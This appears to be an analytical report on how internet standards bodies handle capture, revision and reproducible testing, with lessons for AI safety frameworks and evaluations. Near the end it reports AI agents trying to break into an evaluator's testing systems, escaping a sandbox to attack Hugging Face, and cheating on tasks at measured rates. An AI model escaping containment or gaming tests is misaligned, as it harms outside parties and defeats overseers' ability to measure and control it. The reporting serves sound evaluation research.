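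That is a good argument, but another part of the ruling is weaker. Wouters found it odd that people demanded a quick move to post-quantum methods while suggesting that those methods might have basic flaws, but the two positions are consistent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a quantum computer will break the older method while a message still needs to be secret, and a 5% chance that someone will break ML-KEM. If the two events are independent, ML-KEM alone fails with a probability of 5%, and the hybrid fails with a probability of 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5%. Anyone who accepts numbers like these should want both a quick move to ML-KEM and a second layer of protection.

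The dispute continued after the ruling. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026), a consultant's account, describes three last calls in the working group. The first ended in December 2025 without consensus. After the third, on 19 July 2026, the chairs declared rough consensus to publish. They put support at "roughly 7/10" among people who had already taken part in the group or had shown expertise. A European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, and one chair replied that they would release no more detail.

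The latest appeal decision in Ivezic's account came on 30 June, when the Internet Architecture Board ruled against Bernstein. On 30 July the IESG (2026) invited the whole IETF to comment on the draft by 13 August.

The result so far does not look much like capture. The draft would become an informational RFC, not a standard, and the official registry would not mark the method as recommended. In August 2026 the IETF published the hybrid as a standard, *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2026). An agency that controlled the group could presumably have got more. Ivezic also reports that two other standards bodies, which write specifications for Wi-Fi and mobile networks, asked the IETF to publish the standalone draft, so the demand did not come only from the NSA.

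The handling of the dispute is more worrying. In July 2026 opponents were recruiting objectors on an outside mailing list, and a defender of the IETF replied in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* that chairs could ignore people who joined only to object. The defender also acknowledged that Mike Jenkins, whom critics had identified as an NSA employee, had sent a first email to the group to support the draft. Discounting newcomers is reasonable if chairs do it on both sides, but outsiders can't check whether they did because the chairs won't publish their method.

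### The power to refuse

Mark Nottingham (2026) argues in *The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards* that working groups are mostly the wrong place to look for capture, because competitors and independent experts usually catch a self-serving proposal and a standard has little power until companies use it. He argues that a powerful company has more influence when it declines to take part or to implement something, especially if it controls an operating system or a browser that everyone else depends on.

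Nottingham once heard an engineer from a very large company announce that its product would not implement a specification, implying that the group need not bother to adopt it. Companies usually refuse more quietly. They may put off reviewing a draft, keep raising concerns, or let the standard come out and never implement it. Many refusals have good technical reasons, and the few people who understand those reasons may all work for the companies concerned. Nottingham thinks people have stopped proposing ambitious standards, such as an open replacement for a social network or an online marketplace, because they expect the large companies to refuse.

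Critics such as Bernstein and Cath are more concerned with who wins the arguments inside standards bodies. Do Not Track and EME support Nottingham's view. Advertisers defeated Do Not Track by not complying, and with EME the W3C had little power to undo what browsers had already done. Standalone ML-KEM supports the critics, at least in part. If government buyers require products to follow a published specification, it affects vendors as soon as it appears, which gives power to the people who decide whether to publish it.

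Nottingham's argument depends on adoption being voluntary. When a law or a large customer requires a standard, a company can no longer simply refuse to follow it, so it has more reason to fight over the wording.

Nottingham proposes that customers pay for alternatives, that public money fund the development of open technology, and that competition authorities act. An authority could, for example, presume that a company isn't breaking competition law when it adopts a standard from a high-quality open process. Nottingham does not want to force companies to implement standards, because that would spread bad ones as well as good ones.

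### The IETF's safeguards

Each year the IETF draws ten volunteers at random to form a nominating committee, which chooses members of the IESG, the Internet Architecture Board and the board of the company that handles the IETF's money. People can volunteer if, for example, they attended three of the last five meetings, in person or online. The organisers announce in advance which public random numbers, such as lottery results, they will use and the formula for turning them into names, so anyone can check the draw.

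The ten voting members of the IETF's nominating committee are drawn at random from volunteers, and no more than two may have the same employer. Without this limit, a company that employed a fifth of the volunteers would have about a one in three chance of getting three or more seats. But area directors, not the committee, appoint the working group chairs, who decide whether a group has agreed.

The community can also remove a leader before their term ends. Twenty people eligible for the nominating committee can petition for a recall, and another randomly chosen committee then decides by a three-quarters majority. This process is meant for serious misconduct and would be far too heavy for a disagreement about one consensus call.

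IETF participants must disclose any patents they know they or their employers hold on what they propose. Otherwise a company could steer a group towards its own invention and ask for money once it was widely adopted. The rule covers only what a participant personally knows, so an engineer at a large company may comply without disclosing relevant patents the company holds. Outsiders can report some of the missing patents, as Simon Josefsson did when he filed a notice of patents that may relate to ML-KEM. The IETF doesn't require participants to disclose other interests, such as a contract that depends on the result.

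Appeals do not always provide an independent second opinion. IETF archives show that Wouters, in his first reply to Bernstein, wrote that there was "clearly consensus" and that an appeal without new information would fail. Months later the IESG gave him the same question to decide. He may well have been right both times, but a decision by someone who had not yet taken a position would have been more convincing.

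The public archives are probably the most useful protection against capture. They made the study by Khare and colleagues possible, and they let people check what leaders say. In an April 2026 complaint, for example, Bernstein objected to a posting in which Wouters had reportedly weighed more than 30 participants in the group against Bernstein alone (cr.yp.to, 2026). Wouters's own published count shows five others had also opposed adoption. But the archives do not cover everything. The IESG may discuss appeals in private, as long as it publishes its decision and reasons, because it believes people speak more frankly that way.

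### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools, has very different rules. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The protocol has two lead maintainers, appointed for life. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to how the protocol is governed, and Bucknall and colleagues found no way for the community to remove them.

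The foundation sells membership in tiers. The top tier, platinum, is limited to eight organisations, and the same eight have held it since the launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. Members of the next tier share one board seat, and the remaining members have none. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter, including any increase in the number of platinum seats.

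Other projects show that this was a choice. Contributors to Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, elect its steering committee for two-year terms. PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models, also has a powerful lead maintainer, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove that person.

Bucknall and colleagues do not accuse anyone of abusing these powers, and they see a possible advantage. A small group can act quickly, which may help it fix a security problem that the rest of the community would rather ignore. A fast-growing project also needs a consistent design. Unhappy contributors can copy the protocol and develop their own version, though few companies would follow them while the largest ones support the original.

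A few companies clearly have the control that the definition of capture requires, but there is no evidence that they have used it to distort the result. If they did, other users would have no vote, no appeal and no realistic alternative.

### What a body for AI safety terms could copy

The IETF randomly selects the ten people who appoint its leaders, with at most two from any one employer. A new body that had to define how much help with a biological weapon crosses a threshold could copy the random selection, but under the same employer limit, five AI developers could fill all ten places. The body would need to limit the seats held by developers as a group, and perhaps also by organisations that depend on developers for most of their income.

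An AI safety standards body could extend the patent disclosure rules used by internet standards bodies to cover other interests. A participant who proposed a threshold would state which of their employer's models it would affect and whether any of those models would need new safeguards. Evaluators would disclose who pays them and whether they sell the test they are recommending. The chair would then know when to ask for better evidence, and no one would be excluded.

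The EFF's failed compromise is also worth reviving. Companies that join could promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing the companies' models in good faith. Without that promise, a developer could help write a definition and then prevent outsiders from checking whether its model meets it.

The ML-KEM dispute suggests two rules for contested decisions. Chairs who give some participants more weight than others should publish how they did so, and nobody should decide an appeal on a question they have already answered. Both rules would take little effort to adopt. The body should also pay the expenses of academics and non-profit groups, since open meetings are of little use to people who cannot afford to attend them for three years.

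A developer could still refuse to adopt the definition. The body could discourage refusals by asking each large developer to state publicly whether it will use the definition and, if not, why. A developer with a good technical reason would lose little by giving it, and customers and legislators could judge the others by their answers.

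## Revision: changing a standard that people already rely on

Mistakes in a definition can be fixed only if the definition can be changed, but changing it gets harder once people use it. Companies have built products around the old wording, laws may cite it, and anyone checking an old claim needs to know which version it referred to.

### Errata, updates and replacements

The IETF never edits an RFC after publishing it. Anyone can report a mistake on the RFC Editor's website. For a standard, an area director usually decides whether to verify the report, reject it or hold it for a future revision. Verified reports appear alongside the RFC.

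An erratum may correct only something that was already wrong when the document was published, such as a formula that contradicts what the working group had agreed. New information does not qualify, and neither does disagreement with the content, so people who lost an argument cannot use an erratum to reopen it. A correction that would make the protocol work differently from what the group intended has to wait for a new document.

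Any other change needs a new RFC, which goes through the usual drafts, last calls and approval. It can "obsolete" an old RFC, replacing it entirely, or "update" it, changing part and leaving the rest in force. Leiba's clarification about capital letters updates Bradner's definitions of MUST and SHOULD, so a reader needs both documents. The 2024 edition of *DNS Terminology* obsoletes the 2019 edition, but the older text is still available under its original number, so anyone can look up the IETF's earlier entry for "lame delegation".

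An old RFC does not show that a later one has changed it. The IETF's web pages add a notice, but a saved copy will not have one. The label "Updates" is also ambiguous, since some authors use it for a correction that everyone must make and others for an optional extension. Two IETF participants, Mirja Kühlewind and Suresh Krishnan, have proposed replacing the label with "amends", "extends" and "see also".

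### Retiring TLS 1.0 and 1.1

Sometimes the IETF wants people to stop using a standard altogether, as with versions 1.0 and 1.1 of TLS, which it published in 1999 and 2006. Both depend on SHA-1, a method of fingerprinting data that researchers broke in practice in 2017. Version 1.2, which supports stronger methods, had been available since 2008.

In March 2021 the IETF published *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (RFC 8996), by Kathleen Moriarty and Stephen Farrell. It prohibits both versions with a MUST NOT and reclassifies their specifications as Historic. It also updates dozens of other RFCs that referred to the old versions. Otherwise, someone building email software from an older specification might still have found an instruction to support TLS 1.0.

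Much of the industry had already started dropping TLS 1.0 and 1.1. The payment card companies told merchants to abandon TLS 1.0 by June 2018, and that October Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that their browsers would drop both versions in 2020. Mozilla briefly turned them back on in March 2020 because some government websites with information about the pandemic still needed them.

Many servers kept accepting the old versions even after the RFC came out. In May 2024 the security company Qualys found that more than a quarter of the popular sites it surveyed still accepted TLS 1.0. Few visitors would have used it, since their browsers no longer offered it. The RFC mainly helped people who needed an authority to cite, such as an auditor telling a company to turn the old versions off.

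### Why the IETF cut its grades from three to two

Until 2011 an IETF standard could pass through three grades: Proposed Standard, Draft Standard and Internet Standard. The IETF planned to publish early, learn from use, and promote the specifications that worked. But most groups stopped at the first grade. Reviewers had come to demand so much of a Proposed Standard that companies already trusted it, so its authors had little to gain from the paperwork for promotion.

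Russ Housley, Dave Crocker and Eric Burger merged the top two grades in RFC 6410. To reach the merged grade, a specification must now have at least two independent implementations that work together, widespread use, no known errors that would stop a new product from working with existing ones, and no unused features that make it much more complicated. Housley, Crocker and Burger also dropped a rule requiring the IETF to review standards that stayed too long in the lower grades, because nobody had been doing the reviews and no harm had followed.

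The change made promotion simpler, but even HTTP did not become an Internet Standard until 2022. So for most of the web's history, the official grade of its main protocol was a poor guide to how well it worked.

### HTML, the standard that keeps changing

The WHATWG's editors, by contrast, often change the HTML standard several times a week. A new feature normally needs interest from at least two browser engines and no strong objection from the others. Whoever proposes it also has to provide tests and report a bug to each browser that does not yet match the new text.

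This way of working grew out of a disagreement. In 2004 the W3C preferred to develop a stricter successor to HTML, so people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera formed the WHATWG to continue work on HTML itself. The W3C returned to HTML in 2007, using the WHATWG's text, but the two groups separated again in 2012. The WHATWG kept editing its standard, while the W3C published numbered versions in 2014, 2016 and 2017. The W3C copied many of the WHATWG's changes and altered others, so the two standards sometimes contradicted each other. Browser makers generally followed the WHATWG.

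In May 2019 the W3C agreed to stop publishing its own version of the HTML standard. Its members would raise their concerns with the WHATWG, and the W3C could endorse snapshots of the WHATWG's text as Recommendations. It first did so in January 2021. The WHATWG's editors and steering group kept the final say over the text.

Writers can still cite a fixed version of HTML. The WHATWG keeps a permanent copy of the standard after every change and publishes a dated review draft about every six months. But a contract that requires a website to follow "the HTML Standard" without specifying a version may require something different next month.

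Some people who preferred this approach thought the IETF cared too little about accuracy. In October 2012 Ian Hickson, then the editor of HTML, complained in an email that the IETF valued "consensus over technical value and running code". Hickson gave the example of having to persuade people that a specification should define how software handles badly formed input. Nottingham (2012) replied by asking who was arguing otherwise.

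Browsers constantly have to display badly formed pages. If the standard does not describe how they do this, the makers of a new browser must work it out by studying the old ones, so it is very useful for editors to be able to correct the standard within days. Fast revision suits browsers because a few companies can update most copies of their software within weeks, which the maker of a hospital scanner cannot do.

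Definitions in AI safety need frequent correction because the technology changes quickly. But a capability threshold can determine whether a model's release was lawful, and a court would need the exact text that applied on the release date. Publishing dated versions and replacing them fairly often would meet both needs better than a page that changes without notice.

### New standards that people were slow to adopt

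The IETF has published several improvements that people took decades to adopt, including HTTPS, which encrypts web pages; IPv6, which provides far more internet addresses than its predecessor, IPv4; and DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to the DNS so that a computer can detect a forged address.

| Technology | First IETF specification | Later adoption |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 2000 | About 40% of pages loaded in Firefox in late 2015, and 81% in February 2020 |
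| IPv6 | 1995 | Under 1% of Google's users in mid-2012, and close to half in 2025 |
| DNSSEC | 1997 | By the mid-2020s, about 5% of .com names had signatures and about a third of users relied on servers that checked them |

Bucknall and colleagues divide the obstacles to adding security later into practical and economic ones. Practical obstacles include the cost of the work and the need to keep older equipment running. Economic obstacles arise when a company gains little from a secure protocol until others adopt it. A secure product also has to compete with an insecure one that people already have, and customers may refuse to pay more for security even if they would have paid the same price had there been no cheaper option.

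IPv6 and DNSSEC faced both kinds of obstacle. A computer with only an IPv6 address cannot connect directly to one with only an IPv4 address, so early adopters had to run both systems. Companies could also put off the change by letting many devices share one IPv4 address. Signing a domain name protects only users whose servers check signatures, and an error in the signature can make the site unreachable for those same users.

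A single website could use HTTPS to protect its visitors without waiting for other sites. But its owner had to buy a certificate, which proves the site's identity to browsers, and renew it by hand. In December 2015 the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing certificates free and automatically. The US government had ordered its agencies in June 2015 to move their public websites to HTTPS by the end of 2016. In January 2017 Google's Chrome browser began to label unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers "Not secure", and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages.

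These changes overlapped, and they followed the Snowden disclosures, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The government order probably mattered least. In 2005 the same government told its agencies to prepare for IPv6, and in 2008 it told them to sign .gov with DNSSEC, but most of the internet did not follow. With HTTPS, a free tool also made the change easy, and browser makers could embarrass any site that refused. A new definition of a capability threshold may need similar help, such as a free set of tests and large customers who ask which version of the definition a developer used.

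### How AI companies revise their safety frameworks

AI companies amend their own safety frameworks, some often. Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Under the July text of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it does not have to give advance notice.

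Anthropic keeps good records of its revisions. Each version of its policy ends with a log of changes, usually with reasons, and the old versions remain on its website. Anthropic also provides marked-up copies for several minor revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest rewrite. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and target date of safety goals that the company has since met or modified. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists what changed in the policy since the previous report.

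OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and reduced four levels of risk to two. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the situation had changed, announce the decision, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

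OpenAI published a list of its changes, but Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the list left one out. The new framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular use, unless OpenAI planned to release their weights (the numbers that make up the model). The omission may have been an oversight, but readers could find the change only by comparing the full texts.

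California's SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The public may therefore learn of a change after it has taken effect. Anthropic meets the law's requirements through a separate compliance document, so the rule may not cover every change to its better-known policy.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

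Anthropic's original policy tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that if its models advanced faster than the safeguards, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic still promised to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but many of the stronger safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry. This version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits Anthropic to delay its most capable models in only two situations. One is when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The other is when it has strong evidence that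 all competitors with such models can make that argument, and its own safeguards fall short of theirs.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

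Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, give another reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or pause.

Critics objected to the change in comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. One had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the "if-then" commitments altogether. Another recalled Anthropic employees saying, more than a dozen times, that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. A third argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word.

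Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. The old policy also had an escape clause in a footnote. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second also allowed it when a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

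The footnote weakens the charge that Anthropic abandoned an unconditional promise, but it does not resolve all of the criticism. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. They still came to view the rewrite more favourably, because they would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports that came with them.

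Nine months later Anthropic slowed down anyway, delaying the first stage of training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. It said it would wait longer if necessary. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

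The delay is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic would never slow down unless forced to. But a voluntary delay gives outsiders little to rely on, because the company can end it whenever it likes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls such measures first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time.

### Telling a correction from a weaker commitment

The IETF's rule for errata suggests how to tell the two apart. An erratum restores what the group had already agreed, and anything else needs a new decision. A similar rule for safety frameworks could have three parts:

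1. Before changing a framework, the company applies the old and new texts to the same cases. These include models it has already tested, models it is about to release, and a few hypothetical ones.
2. If the new text demands at least as much in every case, the company can adopt it at once and explain why.
3. If the new text demands less in any case, the company calls the change a weakening. It publishes the reasons and a marked-up copy 60 days in advance, and gets approval from people with no financial stake in the result. The old text still applies to any model already in training.

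A company could treat looser wording as a correction only if records from before the dispute showed that the old wording did not express what the company had meant.

The rule would have covered several small changes. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger security standard, it changed a footnote so that the standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Both changes made the policy less demanding, though they may have been sensible.

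A revision in April 2026 is harder to classify. One threshold depended on whether AI could compress two years of progress into one. Readers could take that to mean doubling the progress of AI itself or doubling researchers' productivity, which is probably easier. Anthropic chose the first meaning. It said on its website that this did not significantly change the substance, but in its change log it acknowledged "some substantive changes" that better reflected its intent. Under the proposed rule, Anthropic would have to produce earlier records of that intent or treat the change as a weakening.

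The February rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0, weakened the policy because it demands less in some situations. Suppose Anthropic is about to cross a threshold without adequate safeguards, and a rival is close behind, but nobody outside that company knows how good its safeguards are. The previous version allowed temporary measures if they kept the risk acceptable. If they could not, Anthropic would have had to pause, because the escape clause applied only to a rival without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, neither commitment to delay would apply, because Anthropic has neither a clear lead nor strong evidence about the rival's safeguards.

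Anthropic's reasons might still justify the change. The ambiguity of the thresholds is mainly a reason to define them better, since dropping the pause did not make them clearer. The argument about competitors is a reason to change the commitment itself, and it deserved a debate before the decision. Anthropic explained the change in detail, but it published version 3.0 on the day the new version took effect, without a marked-up copy. Sixty days' notice would have let employees, customers and legislators respond while the old commitment was still in force.

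Companies might respond to such a rule by promising less. That would be a loss, though outsiders could rely more on the promises that remained. The rule would also need an exception for emergencies, such as a required safeguard that turned out to be dangerous. The company could suspend the safeguard immediately, publish its reasons that day, and have the disinterested group review the decision afterwards.

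A company that adopted this rule voluntarily could repeal it just as easily. California could prevent that by amending SB 53 to require developers to publish their justification before weakening a framework, instead of up to 30 days after.

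## Evaluation protocols: tests that independent groups can repeat

A company can weaken a capability threshold without changing its framework, by changing the test used to decide whether a model has crossed it. Outsiders can catch this only if the company describes its evaluation protocol clearly enough for someone else to run it and get about the same result. The IETF and the W3C face a similar problem with every specification they publish, and they check that the text is clear enough by having people implement it.

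### Two programs from one text

Suppose a specification limits messages to "a length of 1,000". One team counts characters, and another counts bytes, the units in which computers store text. In the usual encoding an "é" takes two bytes, so the second team's program rejects some messages that the first team's program accepts. Neither team made a mistake, because the specification doesn't say which unit to count. If one team had written both programs, both would have counted the same way and nobody would have noticed the gap.

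RFC 2026, the IETF's 1996 rules for its standards process, required at least two independent implementations before a specification could rise from the first grade to the second. The implementations had to come from different code bases and work together. Before the specification could advance, the group had to remove any option that fewer than two implementations supported. A 2011 reform merged the top two grades and let groups point to widespread use instead of running formal tests.

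W3C groups rely heavily on shared test suites. The largest, web-platform-tests, is a public collection of well over a million small checks that anyone can run. Each check gives a browser a piece of a web page and compares the result with what the standard requires. When two browsers disagree, one of them may have a bug, the check may be wrong, or the standard may allow both results. Agreement between Chrome and Firefox is good evidence that the standard's text is clear, but agreement between Chrome and Microsoft Edge is much weaker evidence because they share an engine.

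AI testers can have the same problem. Many of them use Inspect, free testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). If two laboratories run the same Inspect files, the second will reproduce the first one's mistakes. To find out whether the published description is complete, the second laboratory has to write the test again from the description alone.

A clear specification can still describe a bad design. Early TCP/IP programs worked together well, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that the protocols had no way to verify where data came from, so an attacker could impersonate a trusted computer. Similarly, two laboratories could get exactly the same score for a model on a biology test that reveals little about whether the model could help someone make weapons.

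### How much did running code matter against OSI?

People often cite the victory of TCP/IP over OSI as proof that basing standards on running code works. Engineers revised the internet protocols as they tested and used them, while the OSI committees tried to finish complete specifications before anyone implemented them. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the need to reconcile so many interests made OSI very complex, and companies struggled to build products that worked together. They also write that the IETF required working implementations with its proposals. This is slightly overstated, because RFC 2026 usually required none for the first level of the standards track.

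TCP/IP had other advantages. The US Department of Defense had paid for its development, and ARPANET had run on it since 1 January 1983. Universities were already using it when the web arrived in 1991, and the web's growth after 1993 made TCP/IP almost impossible to displace. A protocol with that head start might have won even if its designers had worked as the OSI committees did. But governments and large manufacturers backed OSI, so its failure needs some explanation. Parts of OSI did succeed, such as its format for digital certificates, which secure websites still use.

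One contest is not enough to separate these causes, but it suggests that the OSI committees found out late how hard their standards were to implement, and that they would have found out sooner if they had built early implementations.

### Terms in one document, method in another

Standards for measurement are the closest precedent for AI evaluations. Browsers have to exchange data with the same websites, so a disagreement between them soon causes trouble. AI evaluations are more like thermometers, which don't exchange data and can be in use for years while giving different readings.

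Around 1990, makers of routers, the devices that pass data between networks, advertised speeds measured in whatever way suited them. The IETF's benchmarking group called this "specsmanship". In 1991 it published RFC 1242, a list of terms edited by Scott Bradner. RFC 1242 defined "throughput" as the highest rate at which a device drops none of the frames (units of data) sent to it, so a rate at which a router lost 2% of frames did not qualify.

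But that definition did not specify how long to test or how large the frames should be. Frame size matters because a router does much of its work once per frame, so the same amount of data is harder to handle in small frames than in large ones. Bradner and Jim McQuaid set out the method separately in RFC 2544, whose final version came out in 1999. The tester sends frames through the router at a fixed rate and counts how many come out. If any are missing, the tester lowers the rate and tries again. For Ethernet, the tester repeats this with seven frame sizes, from 64 to 1,518 bytes, and the trial that determines the result must last at least 60 seconds.

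Because the terms had their own document, the group could write methods for new kinds of equipment without redefining "throughput" each time. Critics of a method could also propose an alternative and be sure it measured the same thing. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* similarly separates standards for AI terminology from standards for measurement.

Some companies later ran the RFC 2544 tests on live networks, for example to check a new customer's connection. In 2012 Bradner and three colleagues responded with RFC 6815, whose title describes this use as "harmful". The test pushes equipment until it loses data, so on a shared network other customers lose data too. Their traffic also distorts the measurement, so the result no longer describes the equipment.

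Tests of AI agents' hacking skills have both problems when the agents can reach the internet. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a test that the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. It did no damage. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents working on a hacking benchmark in July 2026 escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An agent with internet access may also find the answer online, and then its score no longer measures hacking skill. An evaluation protocol should therefore specify where testers should not run it, as RFC 6815 did for router tests.

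### Deciding whether two measurements agree

The IETF also defines measurements of the internet, such as one-way delay, the time a packet takes to travel from one place to another. According to Ciavattone, the working group for these metrics had been looking for a way to promote them to higher grades of standard since 2001. Measuring devices do not communicate with each other, and wide use does not show that they measure the same thing.

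Geib, Morton and colleagues (2012), in *IP Performance Metrics (IPPM) Standard Advancement Testing* (RFC 6576), proposed a substitute for working together. Two independent implementations of a metric should give statistically equivalent results under the same network conditions. Their procedure has five main steps:

1. Testers check each device separately against the text. Suppose both devices should treat a packet as lost after two seconds. On a path with a one-second delay, they should report a delay for every packet that arrives. On a path with a three-second delay, they should report every packet as lost.
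2. They match the conditions. Both devices use the same settings where possible, and their packets travel through the same tunnel during the same period, so that they take the same route. A machine can add artificial delays or losses to both.
3. They compare each device with itself. Repeated measurements should pass the Anderson–Darling test, which asks whether several sets of numbers could plausibly have come from the same source. It compares the whole spread of the numbers as well as their averages.
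4. They compare the devices with each other using the same test, with at least 100 measurements from each, and record the finest scale at which the devices agree. Two devices may match to the nearest millisecond but not to the nearest tenth of one.
5. If the devices disagree and known sources of error do not explain it, the testers examine both devices and the exact wording of the definition. If the wording allows both readings, the working group changes the wording.

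The main purpose is to evaluate the definition, so a disagreement between two competent teams is useful even if neither device is at fault.

With few measurements, almost any two devices will pass the statistical test, so a pass may only mean that the testers collected too little data. With very many, the test detects differences too small to matter, and Geib and colleagues mention a case with 8,192 measurements in which it always failed. They therefore suggest another limit, under which the gap between two devices may be no larger than the gap a single device shows when compared with itself, plus an allowance the testers set in advance for known differences.

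Testers may also correct for a constant difference. In an invented example, one device reports an average delay of 5,029 microseconds and the other 6,581, and the two sets of results fail the test. After the testers subtract 1,552 microseconds from the second set, the two pass. One possible cause of the difference is that the second device sends larger packets, which take longer to transmit. The testers must record any correction. A correction is sensible when they know the cause, but correcting for an unknown cause could hide the kind of disagreement they are looking for.

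In a trial whose results the IETF published in RFC 6808, engineers compared one-way delay measurements from an AT&T system and a Deutsche Telekom system, sending packets through tunnels across the real internet. One comparison of two samples failed, but a comparison using four samples from each system passed, which shows that a single comparison can mislead. The IETF accepted the equivalent results as evidence that the definition of one-way delay was clear, and a revised version of the definition became an Internet Standard in 2016.

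The trial was easier than it might have been because engineers from the same two companies had written RFC 6576, and so had discussed the definition with each other for years. A team that knew only the published text might have read it differently.

### Joint tests by AI safety institutes

Government AI institutes from several countries formed an international network in November 2024 and began to test models together. For the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on answering from a given text without inventing facts, and on its abilities in several languages. They reported that small differences in method and the techniques companies use to run a model efficiently could both affect the results. For example, a hosting company may store a model's weights less precisely to save money, so the same model can answer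 differently on two hosts.

Singapore led a second exercise, on safeguards in ten languages. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two models with downloadable weights. Human reviewers and another AI model judged whether the answers were acceptable, and they did not always agree. The participants concluded that the reviewers needed clearer guidelines and that testers should try out an AI judge's instructions before relying on them. In the terms of RFC 6576, they had found unclear wording. The safeguards also varied between languages, but different people reviewed each language, so a gap between French and Telugu could have come from the model, the translation or the reviewers. Two separate teams working on the same language could have helped to distinguish these causes.

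The third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on hacking. The participants focused on how to run such tests, not on ranking the models. Because they used tasks from public benchmarks, this exercise, like the earlier ones, showed more about running a shared test than about whether an independent group could rebuild it from a description.

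### What testers should report

A second team cannot repeat a test if the first report leaves out how many attempts the model had. Several groups have written lists of what these reports should include.

STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, covers tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Developers who follow it explain which threat a test relates to, how they built and scored it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, and how people did on the same tasks. In January 2026 the American standards agency NIST published draft guidance on choosing and running automated benchmarks for language models in general, and on analysing and reporting the results.

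The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent testers, set minimum conditions for outside evaluations in its first standard, AEF-1, including the evaluator's independence from the developer and access to the model. These conditions matter because an evaluator who follows STREAM perfectly can still produce a misleading report if the developer provides only a restricted version of the model or can stop publication.

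None of the three has an equivalent of RFC 2026's rule on implementations. A developer can report everything on the list without anyone having to repeat the test. The lists do make repeating it much easier, because the second team doesn't have to guess the settings.

### How often do agents cheat?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs. Faisal reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. The rates are averages over 25 scenarios and have wide margins of error. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is too wide to separate it from models with similar rates. Chance does not, however, explain the gap between the lowest and highest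 rates.

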